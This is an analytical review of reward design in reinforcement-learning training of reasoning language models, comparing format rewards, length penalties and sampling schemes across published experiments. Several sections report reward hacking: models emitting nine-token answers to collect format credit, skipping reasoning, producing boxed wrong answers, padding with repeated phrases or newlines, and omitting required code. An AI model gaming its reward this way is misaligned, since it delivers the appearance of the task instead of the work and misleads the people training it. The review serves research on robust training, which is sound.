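rStar2-Agent's loss also weights tokens equally, and its reward checks only the answer. Shang and colleagues put their preference for clean tool use into the sampling. For each problem the model writes 32 responses, and training uses 16 of them. The procedure, called Resample on Correct, keeps a random half of the wrong responses. It also keeps half of the correct ones, but picks them with probability inversely proportional to a penalty score $p_{\text{err}} + p_{\text{format}}$, where

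$$p_{\text{err}} = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if there are no tool calls} \\ \dfrac{\text{failed tool calls}}{\text{all tool calls}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$p_{\text{format}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if there are no answer tags} \\ \min\left(1, \dfrac{\text{answer tags} - 1}{\text{turns}}\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A turn is one stretch of the model's writing between tool results. A correct response with one failed call out of four and one surplus answer block in five turns scores $0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45$. A correct response with one failed call out of ten and no surplus block scores 0.1, so it has 4.5 times the weight in the draw. A response that solves the problem without any code scores 0.5, the same as one in which half the calls failed. Shang and colleagues chose that default "to encourage tool usage", which is a preference about method, since both responses are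 correct.

Moving the preference into the sampling keeps the incentive, because responses that are dropped add nothing to the update. If a correct response has advantage $A$ and survives with probability $q$, its expected contribution is $qA$. If clean responses survive 80% of the time and messy ones 20%, the clean ones count four times as much, as if the reward had given them a larger advantage. Shrivastava and colleagues call this kind of filtering "implicit reward shaping". Their method trains on only the shortest responses from a larger group, and it cut the growth in length by 46% to 71% across several benchmarks while maintaining accuracy. A badly written preference can still do damage in the sampling, which is where Shang and colleagues applied the rule against repeated phrases that backfired.

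The sampling version is still gentler than a penalty in the reward. A messy correct response may be dropped, but under a 0/1 reward it never gets a negative advantage, so the update does not push the model away from trying code. A deduction for each failed call could put the same response below the group average. Also, if all 32 responses are correct, the 16 kept by sampling all have a reward of 1 and an advantage of zero, whereas under GRPO even a tiny reward bonus for clean code would determine the group's whole update.

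### Can a wrong answer benefit?

Supporters of minimal rewards can accept all this and reply that a model can't earn reward from a gate or a cap without a correct answer. That is true of answer extraction and token limits. The average reward is then the share of responses that finish and give a correct answer in the right place, and it can't rise unless the verifier accepts more answers.

A graded brevity bonus doesn't have this property, even when it applies only to correct answers. Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained a model with an earlier reward of that kind and saw training accuracy fall at first while the total reward rose. The model was getting fewer answers right but earning a larger bonus on the rest. The reply therefore supports a plain cap over a graded bonus, but it doesn't cover every gated term.

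It also depends on a loose cap. Li and colleagues rewarded only correct answers under 200 tokens, which gives the same rewards as a 200-token limit, and both of their models collapsed into nine-token guesses. Such a collapse is unlikely with a 15,000-token cap and answers that are hard to guess. But even a loose cap can lower accuracy on the hardest problems, as the AIME results show, and that is a loss for designers who would accept longer answers in exchange for higher accuracy.

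The reply does not apply to the division by length. A long wrong answer is penalized less per token than a short one, so the model can benefit from writing more without solving anything. This incentive is also the easiest of the four to remove. *What Broke & Why* recommends Dr.GRPO's small change to the loss when responses keep getting longer and accuracy does not improve.

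## What experiments show about adding and removing format rewards

A verifier gives no reward for an answer it can't extract, so even a minimal training recipe enforces some format. A few experiments test the effects of adding or removing an explicit format reward. Most measured accuracy and response length. Some researchers also read the responses and described shortcuts, but none counted how often the model exploited the format reward.

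### A strict rule about answer boxes

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train ten base models from several families on about 8,000 school and competition mathematics problems. Their standard reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no format term. Training with this reward raised every model's average score on six benchmarks, for example from 10.6% to 22.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 40.3% to 55.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

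They compared this with a stricter reward that gave −1 to any response without its final answer in a box. Under the strict rule, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer, its accuracy did not improve, and training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the rule from the start, but later in training its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter.

Zeng and colleagues explain that many base models can't follow the format at first, so the rule penalises correct solutions. In an invented group of eight responses, two are correct but have no box, two are wrong but have a box, and four are wrong and have no box. Under the standard reward, the two correct responses get an advantage of +1.73 and the rest get −0.58. Under the strict rule, the two boxed wrong answers score 0 and the other six responses score −1. The boxed wrong answers therefore get an advantage of +1.73, and the other six, including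 the two correct solutions, get −0.58.

This explains Llama's failure better than Qwen's, because Qwen rarely left out the box. Llama also doesn't seem to have failed by collecting format points instead of solving problems. When Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B without a format term on problems that were too hard for it, its responses also got longer with no gain in accuracy. In both cases, the model may have earned too little reward for correct reasoning to learn from it. The format comparison measured accuracy and length, which aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

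Their rule is also harsher than a typical format bonus, because it ranks a wrong answer in a box above a correct answer without one. The results are good evidence against that ranking for weak base models, but they provide little evidence about the effect of a small bonus.

Zeng and colleagues recommend keeping answers checkable while leaving the model free to explore. Verma prefers a strict verifier that accepts only a single boxed answer. He warns that a program that searches the text for a likely number can reward text that only looks like an answer. To avoid the problem of weak models, he would first teach them to box their answers, using a prompt and some worked examples.

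Teaching by example can lower a model's final accuracy, however. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on short worked solutions before reinforcement learning. The model started higher but reached a lower final accuracy than one trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, and 500 steps of fine-tuning reduced final accuracy more than 100 steps did.

### Format points without correct answers

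Verma describes a failure in which the format reward climbs to 1.0 while accuracy stays at zero. The model can't yet solve the problems but can easily put a number in a box, so it learns to produce confident, well-formatted wrong answers. He says this failure is behind the most common complaints in community threads.

His chapter on it names no model or dataset and gives no training data, so it is better read as a description of a common problem than as an experiment. It also has no comparison run without a format reward. The model's accuracy would probably have stayed at zero in such a run too, because a model that solves no problems can't learn from an outcome reward.

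In an experiment covered in the next chapter, Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics with a binary reward and eight attempts per problem. In about 70% of the training steps, every attempt failed and the model did not change. A format bonus would have trained the model on formatting in those steps. That might be harmless, but the reward curve would have looked like progress.

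He recommends gating the format reward, which would fix the misleading curve but not help a model that never answers correctly.

### A forecasting model that stopped reasoning

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to train Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas would score better on a given benchmark. They wanted the model to reason before choosing. It received +3 for a correct choice and −3 for a wrong one. It also gained 0.5 for including a reasoning tag and 0.5 for marking its answer, and lost 0.5 for omitting either.

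Near step 24,000, the responses suddenly became very long and the reward dropped sharply. The length then fell to nine tokens and stayed there, while the reward recovered to its earlier level. The model was writing only what it needed to earn the format and answer rewards, with no reasoning.

Mule and colleagues call this reward hacking, based on the reward and length curves and on reading the responses. Accuracy would not have revealed it, because the model trained this way lost the explanations its designers wanted but still scored 72.7%, slightly more than the 71.4% of a version that kept its reasoning. A prediction counts as correct only if the model picks the better idea with the two shown in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%.

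The format reward gave the model no incentive to drop its reasoning, because a response with full reasoning earned the same format credit as one with none. The answer reward did not favor reasoning either, and the task may not have required much. When Mule and colleagues instead fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to output only the label, it scored 77.1%, the best result in their comparison.

The collapse may have started when the burst of long responses hit the output limit, which Mule and colleagues set at 3,600 tokens, and scored worse than short guesses. A response cut off before its answer would score −3 or −4: −3 for the answer, −0.5 for the missing answer marker, and plus or minus 0.5 for the reasoning tag. A short, well-formatted coin-flip guess averages +1. Without the format terms, the guess would average 0 and the cut-off response would score −3, so guessing would still score much higher. This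 explanation assumes that the long responses hit the limit, which the paper does not say.

The same reward also produced different behaviour in other runs. Mule and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 170 examples with reasoning taken from research papers, then trained it with reinforcement learning. With DAPO, the model kept giving coherent reasons. With Dr.GRPO, its reasoning shrank to superficial claims, such as calling one idea "more recent" when neither idea had a date. Both versions scored 71.35%. The format terms were identical, so they can't by themselves explain the difference.

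Mule and colleagues tried to fix the problem without the extra examples by penalising responses under 600 characters and strengthening the penalty for drifting from the original model. The model then repeated three or four sentences before giving its answer. Like the repetition rules that developers add after a length bonus, this fix measured the amount of text, while the designers cared about its content.

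All of these runs included the format terms, so the paper can't show directly whether those terms caused the collapse. A different experiment that also used a choice between two options removed them.

### A judge that skipped its reasoning without format checks

In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters as judges that predict which of two responses to a prompt is better. In the first of two turns, the judge picks a few criteria, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems with each response. In the second, it rereads the responses in light of those problems and decides.

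Jiao and colleagues gave a reward of 0 for a correct decision, −10 for a wrong one, and −100 for any output that broke the two-turn format. When they removed the format checks, the model skipped its reasoning and produced only the final answer, and its benchmark accuracy fell below that of the full method. They don't report how often the model took this shortcut.

In this case, a reward for the right choice was enough to produce answers without reasoning, with no format term involved. The answer reward is therefore the more likely cause of the nine-token collapse too. The format terms in the forecasting experiment did not prevent that collapse, probably because a model could satisfy them with an almost empty response. Jiao and colleagues required a much more elaborate structure, and the reasoning inside it helped. Removing the second turn alone lowered the 14-billion-parameter judge's score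 on one benchmark by 3.7 points.

A penalty of −100 for malformed responses outweighs correctness while the model is still learning the format. For example, if a group has four correct judgments, three wrong ones and one malformed response, the advantages are +0.51, +0.20 and −2.62 respectively, so the update favours even the wrong judgments. This effect ends once the model reliably follows the format.

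The strict box rule that broke Llama-3.1-8B also ranked every malformed response below every well-formed wrong one. Its penalty was only −1, yet the training run with a penalty of −100 succeeded. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the size of the penalty can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the Qwen3 models had already learned to follow instructions, whereas Llama-3.1-8B was a base model. Another difference is that the judge's format contained the reasoning its designers wanted, while the box only marked where the answer was.

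### Training on format alone

If a format reward is an easy proxy, training a model on that reward alone should show its effects. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* reports this experiment. The researchers rewarded any response that had valid mathematical notation inside a box, whether or not the answer was right. For comparison, they trained the same models with GRPO using a reward for correct answers.

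With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the two rewards produced almost the same accuracy for the first 15 steps. According to the researchers, those steps accounted for about 85% of the total improvement. From then on, the model trained on format barely improved, even after 100 steps.

A third reward added a length term that was highest at half the 3,072-token limit. A badly formatted response could not earn a positive reward, but a wrong answer could earn the maximum reward. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. The last column is the gain from the format reward as a share of the gain from rewarding correct answers.

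| Model | Start | Correct answers | Format only | Format and length | Format-only share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 77% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, with extra training | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 101% |
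| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 44% |

The format reward helped partly because the starting model often lost credit for bad formatting. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B formatted 87.3% of its answers correctly before training and got 61.7% right. Training with the format reward raised these figures to 96.3% and 70.1%. If only well-formatted answers could count as correct, the share of well-formatted answers that were right rose from 71% to 73%, compared with 78% after training on correct answers. Most of the gain from the format reward therefore came from making more answers readable to the verifier, and only a little from better mathematics.

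Reinforcement learning wasn't essential for this gain. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model on its own well-formatted responses, again without checking the answers, it scored 71.3%.

The plateau is expected under GRPO. If failures were spread evenly, at 96.3% compliance about 74% of groups of eight would contain only well-formatted responses, whose equal rewards provide no training signal. Equal rewards also help to explain why the model did not collapse into boxed guesses, because a complete solution already earned the same full marks that a guess would have.

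These results support the claim that models learn easy reward terms first, but not the claim that this must hurt accuracy. They also give another reason to distrust quick early gains under an outcome reward, because these gains may come mostly from learning where to put the answer.

### Length added to format

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the reward for format and length beat the reward for correct answers by 3.8 points on average. More than half of that margin came from answering two more questions correctly on the 30-question AIME, so it is weak evidence that the format and length reward was better. But on most of the models, that reward came close to the correct-answer reward without using any known answers.

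*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* measures repeated text as a partial check for reward hacking. Repetition stayed low once the early formatting faults had disappeared. But the researchers found that some responses to hard problems repeated phrases while switching between approaches, and they suggest that the model may have exploited the length reward this way.

The shape of the length term mattered. The researchers also tried an earlier reward that added a bonus that grew steadily with length to the reward for correct answers. By step 54, 52.9% of responses hit the token limit, and accuracy suffered badly. This reward worked worse than one that didn't depend on correctness but gave no bonus for extra length past half the limit.

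### How far the result depends on Qwen

Rewarding format alone produced 77% to 91% of the gain from rewarding correct answers on Qwen models, compared with 59% on the Llama model and 44% on Mathstral. For its combined reward, the paper compares final scores, which makes the gap look smaller because those scores include what each model could do before training. The Llama model's final score with the combined reward was 92% of its score when rewarded for correct answers, but its improvement was 85% as large.

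DeepSeek-Math-7B appears to be an exception, but its starting score of 0.3% is suspiciously low. The base model scored 1.0% on MATH500 in this study, while Zeng and colleagues measured 19.4% with their own prompts and scoring. Much of its apparent improvement probably came from producing answers that the verifier could parse. A similar effect may have inflated the Qwen results, since Liu, Chen and colleagues found that Qwen's mathematics template, which this study also used, lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score before training.

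Qwen2.5 models may have seen some older benchmark questions in their original training data, so the researchers used three benchmarks that they believed the models had not seen. The average score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 5.2% to 14.6% with the format reward and to 16.3% with the reward for correct answers. Memorised test answers therefore don't explain the main result.

It is harder to rule out that the results depend on prior mathematical ability, because all six models specialise in mathematics or had extra training before the experiment. Before training on format, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already solved 94.0% of MATH500 with 64 attempts per problem, and it solved the same share afterwards. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* concludes that reinforcement learning mainly brings out knowledge the model already has, and accepts that the method would bring limited gains on a weak base model.

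Zeng and colleagues, however, found that rewarding correct answers raised the share of problems Mistral-Small-24B solved within several attempts by 13 to 30 points, even with as many as 128 attempts. So the close match between format and correctness rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B shouldn't be taken as a general limit on what an outcome reward can teach.

### When a format term helps or hurts

Before adding a format term, it is most useful to know how well the starting model already follows the format. If it nearly always complies, or learns to within a few steps, a bonus may be unnecessary, as Open-Reasoner-Zero found for answer tags. If the model often breaks the format while getting some answers right, a strict penalty can push it away from its correct solutions, as probably happened to Llama-3.1-8B. This doesn't explain Qwen-2.5-7B's late decline, since that model complied from the start.

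The other condition is whether a response can earn the format reward without being correct. This was true in every case here, including the successful ones, so it is not enough to cause failure. The danger is greatest when the model follows the format easily but rarely solves the problem, because formatting then determines most of the updates. Gating, which gives the format reward only to correct answers, removes that incentive, but none of these experiments compared a gated format reward with an ungated one. Gating also wouldn't have preserved the forecasting model's reasoning, because its nine-token responses often contained the correct answer and would still have earned the format reward.

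## What experiments show about length penalties on tasks with checkable answers

A format bonus loses its effect once nearly every response has the format, but a length penalty may never lose its effect, because a model can usually shorten its responses further. The damage to accuracy is easiest to measure on tasks with exact answers, such as competition mathematics and logic puzzles, because a program can check whether the shorter responses are still right.

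Experiments with length penalties have produced conflicting results. ByteDance reports that a length penalty raised its model's AIME score, but in the JustRL experiments, the model scored lower with the same kind of penalty. Other researchers saw accuracy fall to zero under a length reward. Differences between the length formulas explain some of the conflict.

### Three length formulas

ByteDance used a fixed threshold in *DAPO* (2025), which introduced the GRPO variant of that name. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. The "soft overlong" penalty then adds

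$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\ \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\ -1 & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the response. With ByteDance's settings, $L_{\max}$ is 20,480 tokens and $L_{\text{cache}}$ is 4,096, so the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens. A response of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5, which leaves 0.5 if it is correct and −1.5 if it is wrong.

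Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, instead compare each response with the others sampled for the same problem. If response $i$ has length $\ell_i$, and the shortest and longest responses have lengths $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$, then

$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

A correct answer receives $\lambda_i$, and a wrong one receives the lower of $\lambda_i$ and 0. This amount is multiplied by a weight and added to the outcome reward. Suppose lengths run from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens and the weight is 1. A response of 4,000 tokens has $\lambda = 0.25$, so it scores 1.25 if correct and 0 if wrong. A response of 8,000 tokens has $\lambda = -0.25$, so it scores 0.75 if correct and −0.25 if wrong.

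The reward in Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, is gated. A wrong answer gets 0, and a correct one gets

$$1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell_i - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the mean and standard deviation cover only the correct responses to that problem, and $\alpha$ is at least 0 and below 1. If correct responses average 4,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000, and $\alpha = 0.4$, a correct response of 5,000 tokens scores $1 - 0.4 \times 0.731 = 0.71$. One of 3,000 tokens scores 0.89.

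With these settings, no wrong answer can outscore a correct one under any of the three. If they cause a collapse, it must therefore happen in a subtler way than a short wrong guess outscoring a long correct solution in the same group.

The three penalties differ in whether they stop applying once responses are short enough. DAPO's penalty has no effect on responses under 16,384 tokens. The other two measure length relative to the model's own current responses, so halving the length of every response would leave every score unchanged, and the shorter responses in the next group would still earn more than the longer ones.

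### What JustRL measured

JustRL (He et al.) is the most direct test of adding a length penalty to a minimal recipe. JustRL trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for 4,380 steps with a 16,000-token context cap and no length penalty. The model's average score on nine mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.7% to 54.9%. ProRL-V2 started from the same model and reached 53.1% with a nine-stage recipe that used scheduled length penalties and about twice the computation.

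Responses shortened from about 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 by step 1,000, then stayed in that range. The cap probably contributed.

He et al. then added DAPO's penalty over the last 4,000 tokens of the allowed length. In another run, they kept the penalty and switched to a more forgiving verifier. They tracked accuracy and entropy, which measures how varied the model's choices of next token are.

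| Training run | AIME 2024 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Base recipe | 55% | 1.2–1.4 |
| With length penalty | 50% | 0.5–0.6 |
| With length penalty and forgiving verifier | 45% | 0.5–0.6 |

Their explanation is that the penalty pushed the model to settle on shorter responses before it had explored what worked. The entropy figures fit this but don't prove it. Liu and colleagues found in *DLER* that words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" tend to have high entropy and to introduce more reasoning, so a model may show lower entropy simply because it reasons less and writes fewer of these words.

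Nothing in the table shows reward hacking. He and colleagues did not measure exploitation or report how the penalised model's responses changed. The formula also makes the usual exploit of guessing briefly unlikely. With responses limited to 15,000 tokens, the penalty should start at about 11,000, so a nine-token guess earns no more for brevity than a 10,000-token solution. The result looks more like an ordinary loss of accuracy, perhaps concentrated on problems that need long solutions.

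He and colleagues suggest that natural shortening may be more robust than explicit penalties, which can create pressure that "models learn to game". They cite *DLER* for this, but *DLER* reports no model gaming a length penalty in its main experiments. Liu and colleagues chose truncation for *DLER* partly because they considered it "simple enough to alleviate reward hacking", and they attribute the usual loss of accuracy to the training algorithm.

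The size of the loss is also uncertain. For the base recipe, *JustRL* reports AIME 2024 scores of 52.6% in its main results, 55% in this comparison and 58% in a training-curve caption. Different checkpoints or test settings probably explain the spread, but it is as wide as the gap attributed to the penalty, and the paper reports no repeat runs. It also reports no run with the forgiving verifier alone, so the last five points of the loss could come from the verifier or from its combination with the penalty.

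The timing of the loss may matter more than its size. The accuracy curves separated only after about 2,000 steps, and many tests of length penalties end well before then. Arora and Zanette trained for about 100 steps, and Liu and colleagues for 450. If the delay is typical, such short tests would miss the loss.

### Why the same penalty helped in DAPO

ByteDance added its techniques one at a time while training the base model Qwen2.5-32B. The soft overlong penalty raised the AIME 2024 score from 38% to 41%. That gain is about one question out of 30, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to.

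One difference is the training setup to which each penalty was added. ByteDance's earlier run ignored truncated responses, which had raised the score from 30% to 36% but left little to discourage overlong responses. The penalty restored some pressure against them. He and colleagues already counted truncated responses as failures, so their penalty added to existing pressure. It also started at a lower token count and applied to a much smaller model.

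Another possible explanation, dynamic sampling, can't be the main one, because ByteDance saw the gain from its length penalty before it added dynamic sampling. This step in the final DAPO recipe discards any group in which all the answers are right or all are wrong. JustRL kept such groups, in which a length penalty determines the whole GRPO update.

Liu and colleagues think the choice of algorithm matters more than the choice of penalty. With ordinary GRPO and a 4,000-token limit, a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy kept falling. Rescaling rewards across the whole batch of problems, instead of within each group, recovered about 3 points. They restored the rest of the lost accuracy by adding dynamic sampling and loosening the limit on how much an update may raise the probability of unlikely tokens. With these changes in place, they tried several earlier, more elaborate length penalties.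 These shifted the balance between accuracy and length, but none made the model more accurate at a given length.

Training with length pressure can shorten responses without reducing accuracy below the starting model's. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 29.8% to 34.4% while its responses shrank from 16,916 tokens to 3,551. JustRL started from the same model and reached 52.6% with a looser length cap, but it trained for nearly ten times as many steps and on different data. These results therefore don't show how much length pressure reduces accuracy compared with training without it.

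Penalties have also worked in smaller tests. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares training with and without a length penalty, both under a 4,096-token limit. The limit alone shortened responses, and the penalty shortened them further while preserving accuracy on MATH500. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) reports that a penalty worked "surprisingly well" for Qwen2.5-7B on a yes-or-no prediction task about stories. That penalty deducted up to 0.5 from the reward in proportion to length, whether or not the prediction was right. But a yes-or-no prediction may need little reasoning, and according to the paper, a length penalty will probably be harder to balance in long-form writing.

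### Length rewards from the start of training

Du and colleagues added a length reward only later in training because they found that it could interfere with the early stages. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization*, tested length rewards applied from the start. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles and repeated the comparison in three open mathematics projects. The table gives average accuracy in percent and average response length at the end of training. ThinkPrune is an earlier method that penalises correct responses only when they exceed a limit, and Short-RL is Yuan and colleagues' proposed remedy.

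| Setting | No length term | Kimi k1.5 reward | Arora and Zanette's reward | ThinkPrune | Short-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 79 / 2,632 | 9 / 33 | 68 / 843 | 76 / 793 | 93 / 535 |
| DeepScaleR | 47.2 / 3,072 | 0.0 / 9 | 35.5 / 1,537 | 45.8 / 1,621 | 48.0 / 1,700 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 43.0 / 840 | 0.0 / 8 | 37.8 / 655 | 40.6 / 682 | 42.9 / 670 |
| SimpleRL-Reason | 42.2 / 791 | 0.1 / 9 | 32.2 / 532 | 39.1 / 598 | 43.9 / 620 |

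The model trained with the Kimi reward lost its ability to solve the problems in all four settings. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to how the reward scores wrong answers. Most answers are wrong early in training, and among wrong answers only length affects the score, so longer ones lose more. The model therefore learns to write less before it has learned to solve any problems. They also found that its responses became less varied in meaning, vocabulary and sentence structure as training went on.

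The outcome resembles the collapse to nine-token guesses that Li and colleagues produced by rewarding any answer under 200 tokens, right or wrong. The Kimi reward, however, never gives a wrong answer more than zero for its length, so a model that is always wrong scores worse on the combined reward than one that solves nearly half the problems at ordinary lengths.

This is better described as a training failure than as reward hacking, the term Yuan and colleagues use, because the final model did badly even on the reward it was trained to maximise. Each update favoured the shorter of several wrong answers, and eventually the model stopped producing the longer attempts that could have received a higher reward.

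Short-RL makes three changes:

- Only correct answers receive the length reward, and the shortest and longest lengths in the formula come from correct answers alone.
- Any correct answer within a set distance of the shortest one gets the full bonus. In the logic experiments the distance was 200 tokens.
- The length reward switches off whenever the accuracy of a training batch falls too far below the best so far, which in the logic experiments meant more than 5 percentage points.

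The first two changes preserved the variety of responses, but accuracy was still unstable in some runs, so Yuan and colleagues added the third. With all three changes, mathematics scores were between 0.1 points lower and 1.7 points higher than without a length term. Mathematics showed nothing like the 14-point gain on logic puzzles, so it is risky to conclude that brevity improves reasoning.

### Restricting the penalty to correct answers is not enough

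Arora and Zanette's reward penalizes length only in correct answers. In their short training runs, a 7-billion-parameter model used 16% fewer tokens on AIME 2024 with slightly higher accuracy. It used 30% fewer on MATH with a loss of about 1%, and about half as many on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with similar accuracy. In longer runs by Yuan and colleagues, the same reward lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 points.

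ThinkPrune ended at similar lengths in those runs but lost only 1 to 3 points. Both methods penalise only correct answers. ThinkPrune's fixed limit may have done less harm because it stops penalising responses once they fit under it, whereas Arora and Zanette's reward always favours responses shorter than the current average. Yuan and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the strength of each penalty could also explain the difference.

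*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tried to isolate the effect of penalising wrong answers. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps with a brevity bonus of up to 0.3 for correct answers, and varied only the weight of the length term for wrong ones. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH500 with an average of 5,553 tokens.

| Weight on wrong answers | Final accuracy | Final length in tokens |
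|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that a length penalty that varies continuously with length leads to collapse if it applies to wrong answers, and that restricting it to correct answers is necessary but not sufficient to prevent collapse. They exempt penalties that depend only on whether a response crosses a fixed length threshold. Training with those penalties remained largely stable in their tests. One of the two runs that penalized only correct answers collapsed, which is good evidence that the restriction is not sufficient. The claim about wrong answers rests on one run per penalty weight. Only one of the five runs survived, and if all five had been equally likely to survive, the survivor would still have been a correct-only run 40% of the time.

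The printed formula also deducts more from short wrong answers than from long ones, the opposite of what the text describes, so it is unclear which version produced the results. Every run included a format reward of 1, the same as the reward for a correct answer, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the format reward from those of the length term.

Their explanation starts from GRPO's rescaling, which cancels the penalty's weight in groups where every answer is wrong. The danger is that a trivial difference in length can get a full-sized advantage, which can also happen among correct answers. Lee and colleagues go further and claim that the advantages in all-wrong groups can grow without limit as the responses approach the same length, but GRPO's formula caps advantages at $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, in a group of 16.

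### How wrong answers distort the comparison

A wrong answer can affect a length penalty even when the penalty doesn't apply to it. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, analyse a reward of $1 - \gamma\ell_i$ for a correct answer of length $\ell_i$ and 0 for a wrong one. If $n$ of the $G$ responses in a group are correct, with average length $\bar\ell_C$, then subtracting the group's mean reward leaves a correct response with

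$$\left(1 - \frac{n}{G}\right) - \gamma\left(\ell_i - \frac{n}{G}\,\bar\ell_C\right)$$

The second bracket should compare the response's length with the average length of other correct responses, but it uses only a fraction $n/G$ of that average because wrong answers contribute nothing to the mean. Peng and colleagues call this the dilution of the length baseline.

In a group of eight responses with two correct, each correct response would have a reward 0.75 above the group's mean without a length penalty. With $\gamma = 0.0001$ and an average correct length of 4,000 tokens, even a correct response of average length would be only 0.45 above the mean. If all eight were correct, the penalty would not lower an average-length response's reward relative to the mean. The penalty therefore weakens the signal for correct answers most on hard problems, where they are rare.

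GRPO can undo this dilution when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If both correct responses have 4,000 tokens, two rewards are 0.6 and the other six are 0, with a standard deviation of 0.26. Each correct response then gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as with no penalty. If they have 2,000 and 6,000 tokens instead, the advantages are 2.33 and 0.90, so the update still reinforces the long solution, but less than the short one. Dilution is mainly a problem for methods that skip the division, such as Dr.GRPO.

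Peng and colleagues propose computing a separate length advantage among only the correct responses and multiplying it by the share of responses that are correct. This makes the penalty nearly zero on hard problems and leaves it at full strength on easy ones. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 2,470 competition problems. The table gives accuracy in percent and average length in tokens.

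| Training | GSM8K | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 85.1 / 1,921 | 25.0 / 11,202 |
| Plain linear penalty | 76.1 / 421 | 23.3 / 10,160 |
| Separate length advantage | 85.0 / 1,211 | 26.5 / 9,616 |

In Peng and colleagues' results, the new method kept its accuracy on both tests, while the fixed penalty lost more accuracy on the easy test, GSM8K, than on the hard one, AIME. The fixed penalty cut responses on GSM8K by 78% and lost 9 points of accuracy there, compared with 1.7 points on AIME. With a second starting model, it lost 10 points on GSM8K and 3.3 on AIME. These losses do not fit the paper's argument that a fixed penalty suppresses necessary reasoning on hard problems and is too weak to remove padding from easy ones.

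Li, Lou and colleagues saw the same pattern when they applied the length penalty only to correct answers. A likely reason is that on easy problems, all the answers in a group are often correct, so GRPO's update depends only on their lengths.

### Side effects on other tasks

A model that learns to be brief in mathematics may also become brief on other tasks. Two researchers looked for this in an informal study, training Qwen3-4B with Arora and Zanette's reward on about 2,400 mathematics problems. Training did not collapse, and accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed about the same.

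The model was then given a text of about 2,500 tokens containing one misspelled word and asked how many spelling errors it contained. Before training, the model checked word by word and was right 94% of the time. After 100 training steps with $\alpha = 0.4$, it was right 84% of the time, and in half of its mistakes it had checked whole paragraphs at once. When told to work step by step, it went back to checking word by word. The test did not include a model trained for 100 steps without the penalty, so the penalty may not be responsible for the whole drop.

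In a programming task, the model had to move one method out of a class and return the complete revised code. A version trained with a heavier length penalty moved the method correctly but often left out later methods that needed no editing. Its performance recovered when the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need editing. The model did the essential work and skipped only the copying, but pasting its incomplete code into a program would still have broken the program.

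Other changes were mild or welcome. The model refused fraudulent requests more tersely. When it followed a planted hint on multiple-choice questions, it more often acknowledged relying on the hint, although the size and direction of the change depended on what counted as an acknowledgement. A comparison of 100 ordinary chat responses showed no clear change in errors, tone or completeness. The researchers found no severe negative effects, but they tested only small models and a penalty that applied only to correct answers.

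The model received no reward for these shortcuts, so they aren't exploits of the training reward. They matter because they did not show up in the mathematics score.

### Rewards for longer responses

Some developers reward length instead, hoping for more thorough reasoning, and the resulting exploits are easier to recognise. The medical model in *Gazal-R1* repeated phrases to increase its length-based reward. In *Chart-RVR* (2025), the chart-reasoning model padded its output with newlines for the same reason.

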